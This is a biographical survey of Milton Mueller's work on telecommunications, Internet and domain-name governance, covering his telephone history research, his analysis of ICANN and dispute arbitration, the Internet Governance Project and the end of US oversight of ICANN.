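# Milton Mueller: A Career in Telecommunications, Internet and AI Governance

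## Telephone history and telecommunications policy, 1976–1998

Milton L. Mueller is an American scholar of communication policy. He is a professor in the School of Public Policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta, and he directs the Internet Governance Project, a policy analysis group that he co-founded in 2004. Throughout his work, he has asked who should coordinate a communication system that many parties share, first about the early American telephone business, later about the Internet's system of names and addresses, and since 2024 about artificial intelligence. He tends to favor competition and private agreement over control by a state or a single company.

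Mueller received a BA from Columbia College in Chicago in 1976. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he then earned an MA in 1986 and a PhD in 1989 from the Annenberg School, the University of Pennsylvania's school of communication. He spent the next three years at a telecommunications research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, first as a research associate and from 1991 as assistant director. In 1992 he became an assistant professor of communication at Rutgers University in New Jersey, which promoted him to associate professor in July 1997. He was also a visiting professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 1995 and again in 1997.

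Mueller's Georgia Tech profile, *Milton L Mueller*, lists institutional economics first among his tools. This is the study of how rules, property rights and organisations shape economic behaviour. A property right is an enforceable claim to use something, keep others from using it, and earn money from it. Institutional economists ask who made a market's rules, who owns what, and what incentives people have as a result.

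Mueller treats interconnection, an arrangement that lets customers of one network reach customers of another, as a question of property as well as engineering. A telephone company with 6,000 subscribers owns poles and wires, but it sells access to those 6,000 people. If the law makes it share that access with a rival, some of the value goes to the rival. Mueller took up this point as a doctoral student, when American regulators were making open interconnection the basis of competition. Mueller (1988) criticized that policy in *Open Interconnection and the Economics of Networks*, which he presented at a conference in Virginia. For his dissertation, *The Telephone War*, Mueller (1989) studied an earlier period when competing telephone companies did not connect at all.

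### The telephone war

Mueller expanded the dissertation into a book, *Universal Service* (1997), in which he set out to overturn an account that most people in the telephone industry took for granted. In that account, Congress committed the United States to a telephone for everyone in the Communications Act of 1934, and regulators carried out the policy with the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), the head of the Bell System. AT&T held a regulated monopoly and used its long-distance revenues to keep local service cheap, and by the time the government broke the company up in the 1980s, 92 percent of households had a telephone. Some historians held that AT&T had pursued universal service in this sense from the beginning, and Mueller counts Peter Temin, Louis Galambos and Alvin von Auw among those who took this view.

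Mueller rejects both sides of the standard debate about why the telephone became a monopoly. Many economists called telephone service a natural monopoly, meaning that one company could serve the whole market at a lower cost than two. Others blamed abuses by Bell, above all its refusal to connect with smaller companies.

Under Bell's early monopoly, the telephone was mostly a tool for businesses in cities. In *Universal Service in Telephone History*, Mueller (1994) counted about 252,000 telephones in 1895, for a population of 69 million. Nine in ten belonged to businesses. Of 7,710 incorporated places with fewer than 2,500 people, only 259 had an exchange, the office where operators connected subscribers' lines.

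Bell's original patents had expired the year before, and thousands of independent companies entered the business. Many opened exchanges in towns where Bell already had one, but the two were not connected, so a subscriber to one could not call a subscriber to the other. People at the time called this "dual service". About 13 percent of users, mostly businesses, paid for both and kept two telephones. Between 1902 and 1910, more than 55 percent of American cities with over 5,000 people had competing exchanges.

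Mueller found, surprisingly, that the independents were as unwilling to connect as Bell was. In 1896 a company in Norwalk, Ohio, a town of 7,000, sued to make Bell's local licensee accept a line between their exchanges. The other Ohio independents begged it to drop the suit because they were afraid it would win. They had exchanges in 75 small towns, while Bell had 31 in Ohio towns of under 10,000 people, and a duty to connect would also have opened the independents' lines to Bell's customers. Mueller's source for the story is a Bell agent working undercover among the independents, so it calls for some caution. But several state associations of independents later passed public resolutions against connecting with Bell.

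Suppose a town has 1,000 telephone users and two unconnected exchanges, A and B, which each charge $5 a month. Each has 550 subscribers, because 100 users pay for both. (The subscriber numbers are invented; the prices come from a model in Mueller.) Someone who subscribes only to A can call 549 other people, while someone who pays $10 for both can call all 999. Now 50 farms outside the town want telephones. If A runs a line to them, its subscribers can call 50 people B's subscribers can't, and some of B's customers will consider switching. B then has to build something too or cut its price. But if the law requires the exchanges to connect, B's customers can call the farms as soon as A finishes the line, without B spending anything, so A has much less reason to build it.

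J. W. Gleed, who spoke for Bell's Missouri and Kansas company, made the same argument to Missouri legislators in 1907. He imagined a rival with 1,001 subscribers and a Bell exchange whose subscribers could each reach 6,000 people. He complained that a law connecting the two would multiply the value of the rival's service by seven at no cost to the rival.

Mueller calls this rivalry "access competition". Companies that do not connect their networks to each other have to compete over how many people their own network reaches. They therefore race to serve places that have no service yet, keep the price of joining low, and sign connection agreements with distant exchanges that are not their competitors.

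The telephone spread quickly in these years. The number of exchanges rose from about 1,500 in 1894 to about 12,300 in 1918. By 1912 the United States had 8.8 telephones for every 100 people, compared with 0.7 in Europe. In 1920 about 30 percent of American households and nearly 39 percent of farms had a telephone. In Iowa, 86 percent of farms had one. Nobody in the 1880s had expected farmers to adopt the telephone faster than people in cities.

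This timing fits the theory well, and there is good evidence that competition drove the national expansion. But competition is a weaker explanation of the differences between states, such as why Iowa did so much better than Georgia. In Mueller's regressions, the independents' share of telephones in 1907 accounts for about 13 percent of the variation between states in farm telephones, while average farm value accounts for about 29 percent. Connecticut and Massachusetts had telephones on 52 percent of their farms, although independents owned only 2 or 3 percent of the telephones there. The independents' share is also a rough measure of competition, since many independents were the only company in their district. Mueller grants that other social and economic differences must have mattered, but does not pursue the point.

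### How the competition ended

Theodore Vail, who returned to lead AT&T in 1907, answered dual service with the slogan "one system, one policy, universal service". In Mueller's reading, "universal" meant that every telephone user could call every other. It did not mean a telephone in every home, and it had nothing to do with subsidies. Vail wanted one centrally managed system, and he accepted public regulation in exchange for the removal of competition. Mueller thinks Vail's best argument was that people in a modern economy cannot know in advance whom they will need to call, so a network that leaves out half the town will eventually fail them.

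The theory of natural monopoly does not explain why the public came round to this view, because it depends on falling costs, and a large telephone exchange cost more per subscriber than a small one. *N* subscribers form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs to connect, so 100 subscribers form 4,950 pairs and 200 form 19,900. As exchanges grew, switchboards became more complicated much faster than revenues rose. Mueller argues that the savings from a single system went to the users, who no longer needed two subscriptions. He calls this "demand-side economies of scope", meaning that a customer can reach more people through one line for a less than proportional increase in the bill.

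Such savings can be uneven, as in the invented town. If the two exchanges merge and the monthly rate rises to $6 because the larger exchange costs more to run, the 100 people who used to pay for both save $4 each. The other 900 pay $1 more, and each can now call 450 more people. The town's total bill rises from $5,500 to $6,000. Whether the merger is worthwhile depends on how much the 900 want to call those additional people, and many may not want to.

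Businesses, which had the most to gain, led the complaints. The Merchants Association of New York told the city in 1905 that two systems would mean either half a service or a double price. From 1901, Bell connected its long-distance lines to thousands of independents that did not compete with it, which drew them away from its rivals. Mueller judges that this hurt the independent movement more than Bell's earlier refusal to connect. In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which freed telephone mergers from federal antitrust law, and within a few years dual service was gone. Mueller does not think Bell simply imposed this outcome, since city councils, newspapers and voters had argued about it for fifteen years.

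### A new meaning for an old phrase

The second half of the argument concerns the history of the term "universal service," which does not appear in the Communications Act of 1934. The Act mainly gathered existing federal powers into a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission, and set up no subsidy. The Commission had authority over interstate calls, which made up fewer than 2 percent of all calls.

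The subsidy arose because long-distance calls pass over local lines, and regulators had to decide how much of the cost of those lines long-distance customers should bear. In 1950 their share was under 3 percent, roughly in line with use. It rose to 5 percent in the early 1950s, after a senator pressed for relief for the small user, but the large increases came after 1965. The Ozark Plan of 1970 in effect counted each long-distance minute three times. By then, on Mueller's estimate, well over 80 percent of households already had telephones, so the subsidy cannot have been the reason they had them.

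AT&T linked the phrase "universal service" to the subsidy for local service in the 1970s, when new long-distance companies such as MCI began to take its customers. These companies did not have to set their prices high enough to subsidize local service, and AT&T needed a public reason to keep them out. Its chief executive, John deButts, defended the regulated monopoly before state regulators in 1973. Two years later Eugene Rostow, a lawyer retained by AT&T, told Congress that the 1934 Act had called for a monopoly devoted to universal service. AT&T failed to keep its competitors out, but its account of the history survived. Congress wrote universal service into the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and Mueller subtitled an article on the subject "myth made law".

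Clayton Miller, chief administrative law judge at Indiana's utility commission, accepted much of this history but resisted the lessons Mueller drew from it. In his review, *Whither Unregulated Access Competition?*, Miller (1997) agreed that competition had spurred Bell to expand and that Vail had coined the phrase "universal service" as an answer to dual service. But he objected that people had seen the social value of spreading the telephone long before the 1970s, and he quoted Alexander Graham Bell's praise of Vail for bringing the instrument "into every home". The quotation is thin evidence of what Vail meant in 1907, because it is a compliment from a biography published in 1921, when about two in three homes still had no telephone.

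Miller's argument from the preamble to the 1934 Act is stronger. The preamble includes the aim of making service available "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States", and he argued that later subsidies served this existing aim, even if nobody planned them in 1934. Mueller had searched the thousands of pages that Congress assembled for the Act and found no concern with how many households had telephones. His finding makes a hidden subsidy policy very unlikely, but the aim stated in the preamble still has meaning.

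The other objection, a practical one, came from Miller, who doubted that a new local company could win any customers in the 1990s without a right to connect to the old one. Mueller's own theory supports this doubt. He writes in the chapter on economics that access competition is difficult or impossible to start once an existing network reaches nearly everyone, and by the 1990s the telephone reached 94 percent of American households. Yet in the chapter on current policy he presents unregulated access competition as a real option, because cable television and wireless companies were building their own networks. Those alternatives did arrive, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, later cited mobile and Internet telephony as reasons to stop treating telephone service as a natural monopoly. But customers of these services can call people on the old network, so the services' success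 is little evidence about competition between closed networks.

### Nebraska, Hong Kong and China

While he was using telephone history to make a policy argument, Mueller also studied an experiment under way in Nebraska. In 1986 the state passed LB 835, which, according to the Nebraska Public Service Commission, deregulated the rates of communications companies "with minor exceptions". An opponent in the Nebraska Legislature (1986) asked why none of the other 49 states had done anything similar. The legislative records also contain a flat prediction that prices would rise and a complaint that the bill protected existing companies at their customers' expense.

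In *Telephone Companies in Paradise*, Mueller (1993) examined what telephone companies do once a state stops controlling their prices and profits. Using data from five midwestern states, he compared Nebraska with its neighbours on local rates, long-distance service, investment and rates of return. The results were mixed. The established companies were conservative and did not use their freedom to expand aggressively. According to Georgia Tech's summary, Mueller's general conclusion was that new competition, rather than regulation or deregulation, was transforming the industry.

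The sample is small, covering five states and a few years, but the finding agrees with the telephone history. Bell had been slow to serve small towns until the independents arrived, and Nebraska's companies stayed cautious after deregulation. Mueller emphasizes the role of competition in both cases. Deregulating a company that has no serious competitor may change little.

Mueller's work on Asia made the case for competition in places where the political obstacles were larger. *International Telecommunications in Hong Kong: The Case for Liberalization* (second edition, 1992) argued for opening the market to competing companies. In a 1994 article, he asked what Hong Kong's transfer from British to Chinese rule, due in 1997, would mean for its telecommunications. He also wrote about a possible telecommunications free trade zone for Hong Kong, Taiwan and the mainland. *China in the Information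 Age* (1996), written with Zixiang Tan, dealt with the dilemmas of reform on the mainland. Tan had spent more than four years in the Chinese government agencies responsible for the industry. Mueller published a case study of the Hong Kong Internet Exchange in 1997. In 1998 he moved to Syracuse University and turned to the fight over Internet domain names.

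## The creation of ICANN and "Ruling the Root", 1998–2003

Mueller joined the School of Information Studies at Syracuse as an associate professor. There he studied the dispute over the domain name system (DNS), the distributed database that translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use.

### What the root controls

When someone types www.example.org into a browser, a computer called a resolver, usually run by the person's Internet provider, looks up the website's numerical address. It first queries a root server, which returns the addresses of the servers for .org. A .org server then returns the address of the server for example.org, and that server supplies the website's address. Resolvers store these answers for a while, so most lookups do not go back to the root, but every name depends on an entry in the root. In the 1990s there were thirteen root servers,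 and they all copied one master list, the "A root".

Names have to be unique for this to work. If two businesses held example.org, some of their customers would reach the wrong one. Somebody therefore has to keep a common list of the names already taken. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, points out in *What's in a Name?* (2002), a review of Mueller's book on the subject, that whoever keeps such a list can also remove a name or give it to someone else.

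In *Rough Justice* (2000), Mueller describes how the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the private non-profit body that has coordinated the system since 1998, used this power to impose rules for disputes over names. Registrars, the businesses that sell names to the public, needed ICANN's accreditation to sell names in .com, .net or .org. To get it, they had to adopt ICANN's dispute policy and write it into their customers' contracts. Anyone who registered a name in these domains therefore agreed to arbitration on ICANN's terms. Customers who disliked the terms could not simply use another root, because most people's computers would not find their names.

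### The fight over new domains

The engineers who built the Internet ran the domain name system informally at first. Jon Postel, a researcher with US Defense Department funding, kept the central records as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). A private company, Network Solutions, registered names in .com, .net and .org under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. The foundation later let the company charge $50 a year for names that had been free.

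By then the World Wide Web had made some domain names valuable. In 1994 the writer Joshua Quittner registered mcdonalds.com and teased the company about it in *Wired*. Postel and his colleagues wanted to add top-level domains alongside .com, but trademark owners were still struggling to recover their names in the existing ones. Network Solutions, which also ran the A root, refused to add any domain without instructions from the National Science Foundation, which had never given any.

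Postel's group formed a committee to create the domains anyway, but Network Solutions refused to recognize it. In early 1998, at Postel's request, the operators of eight root servers began copying his list instead of the A root. As Zittrain notes, they did this work by informal agreement, without contracts, and no law settled who was in charge.

The US Commerce Department took over the problem and in June 1998 published a policy statement, the White Paper, which called on the private sector to form a non-profit body. Rival groups spent the summer drafting bylaws, and the Department was able to choose among them. The resulting body was ICANN. Under pressure from the Department, ICANN's founders promised that Internet users would elect half the board. The Department kept the final say over the root until 2016.

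### The argument of the book

Mueller (2002), in *Ruling the Root*, explained these events with the theory of property rights he had applied to the telephone. His account begins with domain names suddenly becoming valuable. Kesan and Gallo (2005), in *The Market for Private Dispute Resolution Services*, quote a passage in which he calls the "Webification" of domain names the critical step. A common or famous word followed by .com could now bring thousands of visitors to a website. Registrars still sold names cheaply to whoever asked first, though people had heard of names reselling for six-figure sums.

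Conflicts over property followed, because trademark law lets several owners use the same word in different countries or trades, but only one of them can hold it in .com. Mueller reports that a computer consultant spent nearly $300,000 defending prince.com against a maker of sports equipment. From 1995, Network Solutions would suspend a name merely because it matched someone's trademark.

Trademark owners then found they could get more from the root than from the courts. ICANN, in a phrase quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Internet Rules* (2002), "ties the need for technical coordination to regulation of the industry" that sells names. It released new top-level domains slowly and in small numbers, and encouraged "sunrise" periods in which trademark owners could register names before anyone else, a privilege ordinary trademark law does not give them. Trademark owners also used WHOIS, a public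 directory of domain name holders. Network administrators had used it to find and fix faults, but Mueller argued that it had become a surveillance tool for trademark owners.

Mueller had written about the allocation of radio frequencies in 1988 and 1993. In *Marc Rotenberg reviews Milton Mueller's new book on ICANN* (2002), the privacy advocate Marc Rotenberg likewise compared the root to the broadcast spectrum, where control over a scarce resource, or one that regulators have made scarce, serves other policy goals. Unlike Mueller, Rotenberg concluded that governance should perhaps be left to governments.

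### What reviewers accepted and disputed

Most reviewers accepted Mueller's history. Salon's *The end of the revolution* (2002) called it the clearest account yet of how the engineers lost control. Zittrain, who had attended the 1998 meetings and helped design ICANN's elections, agreed that the organisation mostly served the government and business interests it was supposed to rise above.

But Zittrain doubted that this mattered as much as Mueller thought. Control of the root gives control only of domain names. An enemy of Napster, the music-sharing service, could at most have removed the name www.napster.com, and people could still have found the site through a search engine or its numerical address. Mueller conceded that names were "not nearly as valuable" as the new regime pretended, and presented the struggle as a proxy war over the whole online economy, a claim Zittrain found sweeping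 and speculative. Later events partly support both of them. *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICANN's dispute policy has spread from three top-level domains to more than two thousand, but still deals only with trademarks in names.

Zittrain also complained that Mueller never says whether the Internet needs a central coordinator at all. Mueller discusses competing roots for several pages without deciding for or against them. His hesitation is surprising, because two competing roots would resemble the unconnected telephone exchanges whose rivalry he had praised. But a telephone subscriber knew which exchange a number belonged to, whereas the same domain name could lead to different sites under different roots. Mueller's article on the question, also from 2002, is subtitled "Creative Destruction or Just Plain Destruction?"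 Zittrain thought competing roots "an awful idea", and observed that they were legal but had attracted little interest in the market.

Mueller and Zittrain also disagreed about elections. Mueller noted that critics of ICANN had won board seats in 2000. Zittrain pointed out that only 130 people had chosen the director for Africa and 3,449 the director for North America, and he feared that a narrow interest could easily capture such a small electorate. ICANN was already preparing to abolish the elections.

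Maureen Sirhal, the *Washington Examiner*'s reviewer, agreed that ICANN had faltered, but thought Mueller had ignored some of its value. It had given customers a choice of registrars, and the likely alternative to ICANN was a slow United Nations body such as the International Telecommunication Union. The fall in prices supports the point about competition. Network Solutions had once charged $50 a year for a name, and Zittrain put the 2002 price at roughly $15, which he still considered inflated.

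Dave Crocker, an engineer who had shared an office with Postel and served on his committee, was far more hostile. In his review of *Ruling the Root* for Cisco, he argued that Mueller had reduced IANA to an arm of the US government and missed the real basis of its authority, the support of the people who ran the network. He also accused Mueller of ignoring the daily work of keeping the system running and of going easy on Network Solutions. Crocker's account of why Postel redirected the root servers rests on his own memory, but readers can check his complaint that Mueller, in an endnote, attributed to Postel an admission that came from the minutes of an engineering board.

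### "Rough Justice"

Mueller tested part of his argument on the Uniform Dispute Resolution Policy, which ICANN adopted in October 1999. To take a domain name from its holder, a trademark owner must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered it and is using it in bad faith. The trademark owner chooses which of several approved organisations will arbitrate, and usually pays the fee. Mueller suspected that letting trademark owners choose would reward the organisations that took away the most names.

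Mueller and his students built a database of the cases and published the results in late 2000. A journal version, *Rough justice*, followed in 2001. By November 2000 there had been 2,166 proceedings, and complainants had won about 80 percent of decided cases. This alone is weak evidence of bias, because ICANN meant the policy for flagrant abuses and about a third of the domain holders never replied. To study the choice of provider, Mueller used the first 621 decisions, from December 1999 to June 2000. The main providers were the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the National Arbitration Forum (NAF) and eResolution.

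| Provider | Decisions | Complainant lost | Average time | Fee for one name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO (Geneva) | 320 | 18% | 45 days | $1,000 |
| NAF (Minneapolis) | 252 | 19% | 37 days | $750 |
| eResolution (Canada) | 49 | 49% | 55 days | $750 |

Price could not explain why eResolution had so few cases. Mueller ran a regression controlling for the complainant's country and the speed of the decision. The odds that a case had gone to eResolution instead of WIPO were about four times as high if the complainant lost. Country mattered most in the choice between WIPO and NAF, since 77 percent of complainants from outside the United States went to WIPO. Mueller concluded that the data in effect proved some "forum shopping", or choosing the tribunal most likely to rule in one's favor.

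He also read the decisions to see why the rates differed. In his view, eResolution's arbitrators kept to the wording of the policy, while many at WIPO and NAF first decided whether the holder was a bad actor and then stretched the wording to justify that decision. One WIPO arbitrator found guinness-beer-really-sucks.com confusingly similar to "Guinness". Results could also vary within one provider. A customer of a car dealer named Quirk registered eight names for a site criticizing the business, and Quirk brought three cases at NAF. Two arbitrators transferred the names in their cases, but the third let the customer keep the names as protected speech.

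The regression shows that eResolution ruled differently or received weaker complaints, but it does not prove forum shopping, because trademark owners may have avoided eResolution for other reasons. It relates each provider to the outcomes of its cases, which complainants could not have known when they filed, and in the first six months they had few earlier decisions to learn from. In a 2002 rebuttal, the International Trademark Association called the statistics inadequate to show bias, and Kesan and Gallo argued that the providers' efficiency better explained complainants' choices.

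Daniel Klerman, a law professor at the University of Southern California, sided with Mueller in *Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes* (2016). Over the first eighteen months, WIPO became almost 20 days slower and still gained 11 points of market share, so speed cannot have been decisive. eResolution's share fell as its complainants began to win less often. But NAF's share fell by 9 points while its complainants' success rate rose by 10, although the theory predicts that a provider gains share when its complainants win more often.

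Better evidence came much later from Adjibi and colleagues at Georgia Tech, who studied 90,153 disputes. They looked at the law firms that represent trademark owners, because a firm that files many cases can learn from them. Of 291 firms that kept alternating between providers, 169 were more likely to choose a provider where they had won more often. These 169, together with a few firms that changed provider after a loss, handled 34 percent of disputes with legal representation. Some may have preferred a provider they knew well, so 34 percent is best read as an upper limit on deliberate shopping. The study still makes Mueller's suspicion considerably more plausible than his own data could.

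Mueller thought the policy itself was sound, but that ICANN should let registrars choose the arbitration providers. Registrars want to protect their customers' domain names, but those customers include trademark owners, and anyone who disliked a registrar's choice could switch to another registrar. He rejected random assignment because it would send cases even to slow or costly providers. ICANN did not adopt his proposal. eResolution closed in November 2001, and complainants still choose the provider.

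### A critic inside ICANN

Before the dispute policy took effect, Mueller wrote in a comment to ICANN, *UDRP too weak on RDNH*, that he did not believe such a policy was necessary or good for the public. But he accepted that ICANN would adopt one, and he proposed changes to make it fairer, especially stronger penalties for "reverse domain name hijacking", in which a company uses a trademark complaint to seize a name from its legitimate holder. He later became a WIPO arbitrator. By late 2000 WIPO had never assigned him a case, and he sat only when a domain holder asked for him on a three-member panel.

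He took much the same approach to ICANN as a whole. His account of the root suggests why, since people who objected to ICANN's rules could not easily move their domain names elsewhere and had to try to change the rules. According to ICANNWiki's *Milton Mueller*, he and Kathy Kleiman co-founded the Noncommercial Users Constituency, which represents non-commercial users of domain names. It was originally one of seven constituencies in the ICANN body that advised on domain names. Business, trademark owners, Internet providers and registrars each had their own, so the noncommercial members needed allies to win anything.

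ICANNWiki dates his term as chair to 2003–2005. He had probably led the group before that, because Crocker complained in his review that the book did not disclose Mueller's "dominant management position" in the group, and the Internet Governance Project's *Dr. Milton Mueller* page states that he chaired it twice. Crocker also objected that Mueller had not mentioned his paid work as an arbitrator. Mueller had disclosed that work in "Rough Justice", but readers of the book needed to know about both roles because it criticizes the dispute policy and describes the constituency.

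Mueller also won election to the council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization, which makes policy for non-national domains such as .com and .org. ICANN created it under new bylaws in December 2002, so he must have joined the council after that. He worked on several task forces on new top-level domains, the issue that had started the dispute, and served on the advisory council of the Public Interest Registry, which runs .org. Syracuse promoted him to full professor in 2003.

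## The Internet Governance Project and the end of US control of ICANN, 2004–2025

In July 2004 Mueller and four other researchers launched the Internet Governance Project (IGP), a partnership between two research centres at Syracuse and one at Georgia Tech. *LAUNCH of INTERNET GOVERNANCE PROJECT* (Klein, 2004) lists the others as John Mathiason and Lee McKnight of Syracuse, Marc Holitscher of the University of Zurich, and Klein himself, of Georgia Tech. The partners planned their research around the United Nations' ongoing review of Internet governance, which was part of its World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005.

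They began with a map of the existing global rules for the Internet and the institutions that made them. Mueller was to present it at a UN consultation in Geneva that September, according to CircleID's *As WGIG Forms, Ideas About Defining Its Scope Circulate*. The chronology in the Internet Governance Project's *What Is Internet Governance?* also lists a 2004 proposal for a framework convention, a kind of treaty that sets out principles and leaves the details for later. In 2005 the group challenged the US government's sole authority over ICANN.

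The Ford Foundation gave IGP its first grant in 2006. Later money came from the US National Science Foundation, the Next Generation Infrastructure foundation and private companies, according to the Internet Governance Project's *About Us* page. IGP's professors, postdoctoral researchers and students write papers, blog posts and comments for regulators. Several have held seats in the bodies they write about, so they know these bodies well but are often judging disputes in which they took part.

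IGP's work on numerical addresses is typical. IPv4 addresses, the older type, were running out, and organisations with spare blocks could sell them. In 2011 Nortel sold a block to Microsoft without going through the American Registry for Internet Numbers (ARIN), the regional registry that allocates addresses. IGP published the first study of this market in 2012, and the next year Mueller was elected to ARIN's advisory council, where he served until 2016. He also studied deep packet inspection, equipment that lets an Internet provider examine the content of its customers' traffic. According to Georgia Tech's summary of one paper, events followed the same sequence in several cases. Providers deployed the equipment secretly, its use became public, activists campaigned against it, and political and then legal proceedings followed.

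Mueller also helped to build the academic field. Scholars who had taken part in the Tunis summit found afterwards that their subject did not fit neatly into any discipline. In June 2006 Wolfgang Kleinwächter and Peng Hwa Ang gathered about 40 of them in a village near Dresden, where they planned the Global Internet Governance Academic Network (GigaNet). Georgia Tech credits Mueller with leading its creation, but in a short history of the network Mueller (2017) shares the credit with a start-up group of fifteen. IGP set up the website and handled much of the administration, and Mueller chaired GigaNet from 2009 to 2014.

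From 2008 to 2010 he also held a part-time chair in the security and privacy of Internet users at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. The Internet provider XS4ALL paid for it, and Mueller kept 60 percent of his time for Syracuse, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Milton Mueller Named First XS4ALL Professor* (2007). In 2015 Georgia Tech recruited him to its School of Public Policy. He took IGP and his frequent co-author Brenden Kuerbis with him. The move brought him closer to Klein, according to the Internet Governance Project's *IGP Moves!* (2015).

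### "Networks and States"

In *Networks and States* (2010), Mueller asked what institutions could govern the Internet in a world of separate states, each with a monopoly of force in its own territory. He saw five ways in which the Internet strains that system. First, people can communicate across borders by default. Second, they can do so on a vastly larger scale than before. Third, control lies with many separate operators, whose networks do not match political boundaries. Fourth, the Internet produced its own institutions, such as ICANN. Fifth, it made group action so easy that people could organise politically in new ways, without regard to nationality. Spinuzzi (2011) lists all five with page references in *Reading :: Networks and States*.

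Much of the book concerns the word "network", which Mueller thought social scientists used too loosely. He distinguished network organisations, which people design and whose membership they control, from associative clusters, which are only patterns of repeated dealings, with no membership and nobody in charge. Governance in a cluster is a by-product of many separate decisions. For example, if one email provider blocks a computer that sends spam, and a hundred others independently do the same, the spammer can no longer reach most people, even though no authority ordered the block.

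Mueller then classified political positions on the Internet based on support for national or transnational authority, and for governing through networks or through hierarchy, meaning orders from above.

| | Networks | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Transnational** | Denationalized liberalism | Global governmentality |
| **National** | Networked nationalism | Cyber-reactionaries |

Mueller thought the usual left-right scale was a poor guide here because it presupposes the territorial state. A socialist and a conservative may both want their government to control what crosses the border.

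His own position was denationalized liberalism. He started from a universal right to send and receive information "regardless of frontiers", and treated Internet users and suppliers as a political community of their own. States would keep many powers, but their sovereignty over information flows would be limited. He argued that if citizens have a right to know that their government is blocking a foreign website, perhaps they also have a right to see it. He was less absolute about property, and wanted to combine private ownership with shared resources. In a 2008 article he had warned advocates of free software against treating sharing as a moral duty in itself.

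Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, welcomed these ideas in the Technology Liberation Front's *Mueller's Networks and States = Classical Liberalism for the Information Age* (2010). He also saw that they implied there could not be much Internet governance. Mueller admitted that this kind of liberalism "needs to answer tough questions" about when hierarchical power is justified.

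His own theory makes the questions harder. In the last chapter he recommends the kind of governance he describes in the third, a by-product of separate decisions. But he also explains how clusters turn into organizations and then into hierarchies once their members start to fight over who benefits, as happened with domain names in the 1990s. Denationalized liberalism therefore needs a way to stop this process, and a presumption in favor of networks does not provide one.

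Marjory Blumenthal pressed the point about security in "Who should govern the Internet?", a 2012 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. She valued Mueller's account of the UN summit but called his approach "utopian populism". She thought he treated Internet security as little harder than controlling spam and was dismissive of efforts to protect children. The first charge is a little unfair, since Mueller argued that police and governments can do nothing about online threats without the cooperation of network operators in many countries. That argument is about who has the means to act, and it applies to much more than spam. The charge about children is more damaging, because many liberals would accept orders from above to protect them, and Mueller gave little guidance on when such orders are acceptable.

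### Whether states still decide

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, had already made a strong case that states would go on writing the rules. In his 2007 essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he argued that governments with large home markets set global standards, and he counted two such powers at the time, the United States and the European Union. In his account, their agreement produces effective global rules, while their disagreement leads to rival standards or ineffective ones. He said they can also hand the work to a private body when that suits them, as they did when they created ICANN because the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) stood in their way.

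In the Internet Governance Project's *Drezner Muffs Internet Governance* (2007), Mueller conceded that Drezner's model worked "about 75-80% of the time" but thought it failed for the Internet. The United States had created ICANN alone, and the Europeans accepted this in exchange for minor concessions. When the two powers later disagreed over ICANN at the UN summit, Drezner's theory predicted that a rival European system with its own root would emerge, but Europe never built one. Mueller added that the Internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, had won worldwide even though European governments opposed them and part of the US government promoted a competing standard.

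He also thought that ICANN had given companies and activists a way to influence the rules without going through their governments, by arguing their case in a global forum. The United States could in principle overrule the outcome, but he thought that if it did so arbitrarily, the participants would leave and ICANN would collapse.

Mueller's history is evidence against Drezner's picture of two powers acting together. It is weaker evidence against the importance of states, because one government set up the regime by itself and kept it under its own supervision, which shows how much a single powerful state could do. The protocols support Mueller's case better, since researchers and companies spread them with only partial help from any government.

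The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued instead in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that a government does not need power over the whole Internet, because it can put pressure on the Internet providers, banks and other companies in its territory. They expected the result to be "a bordered network" (quoted in the review essay *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*). Mueller (2006), in *The New Cyber-Conservatism*, called their triumphalism premature. In early 2011, President Mubarak used the sort of power Goldsmith and Wu had in mind when he cut off Egypt's Internet access. But they were writing about what a state can do within its own borders, and it was still an open question whether states would also control the shared systems that every country depends on, above all the root.

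### The end of US oversight, 2012–2016

ICANN had a contract with the US Commerce Department to keep the authoritative records of top-level domains, address blocks and protocol numbers, tasks known as the IANA functions. The law article *Multistakeholder Regulation* recounts that the Department periodically renewed the contract with minor changes. Mueller had objected to this arrangement for years, but unlike most of the governments that objected, he wanted less state control rather than more. In *Networks and States* he wrote that a true transnationalist would reject the dominance of one country as "cyberimperialism".

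Mueller described the end of US control of ICANN to Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*. The United States was promoting multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part in making rules. At an ITU conference in late 2012, other governments attacked the contradiction between this principle and Washington's special power over ICANN. Mueller believes the Obama administration then concluded that it could resolve the contradiction only by giving up that power. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Control of ICANN played no part in the surveillance, but Mueller thinks it was "not entirely unfair" for people to connect the two.

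In 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role if the Internet community could agree on a replacement. That year Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference where speakers from government, business and civil society queued in separate lines and took turns at the microphone. Mueller calls it the peak of the multistakeholder idea.

That year IGP proposed separating the IANA functions from ICANN. ICANN both made policy for domain names and kept the records that put the policy into effect, and in *Ruling the Root* Mueller had traced its power over the industry to that combination. Having a separate organization keep the records would have weakened that power. In July Mueller joined the IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group, whose job was to combine the technical communities' plans into one. Other IGP members worked on rules to make ICANN answerable to someone other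 than the US government.

The community adopted a compromise in which the records went to Public Technical Identifiers, a new organisation that is legally separate from ICANN but remains its affiliate. IGP says the design drew "in part" on its paper, though the outcome fell well short of full divestiture. ICANN also rewrote its bylaws and accountability rules, because the US government had made reform a condition of the transfer. Governments remained advisers, as IGP wanted. But the reforms did not restore the public elections that Mueller had defended in ICANN's early years, and ICANN is still a California corporation.

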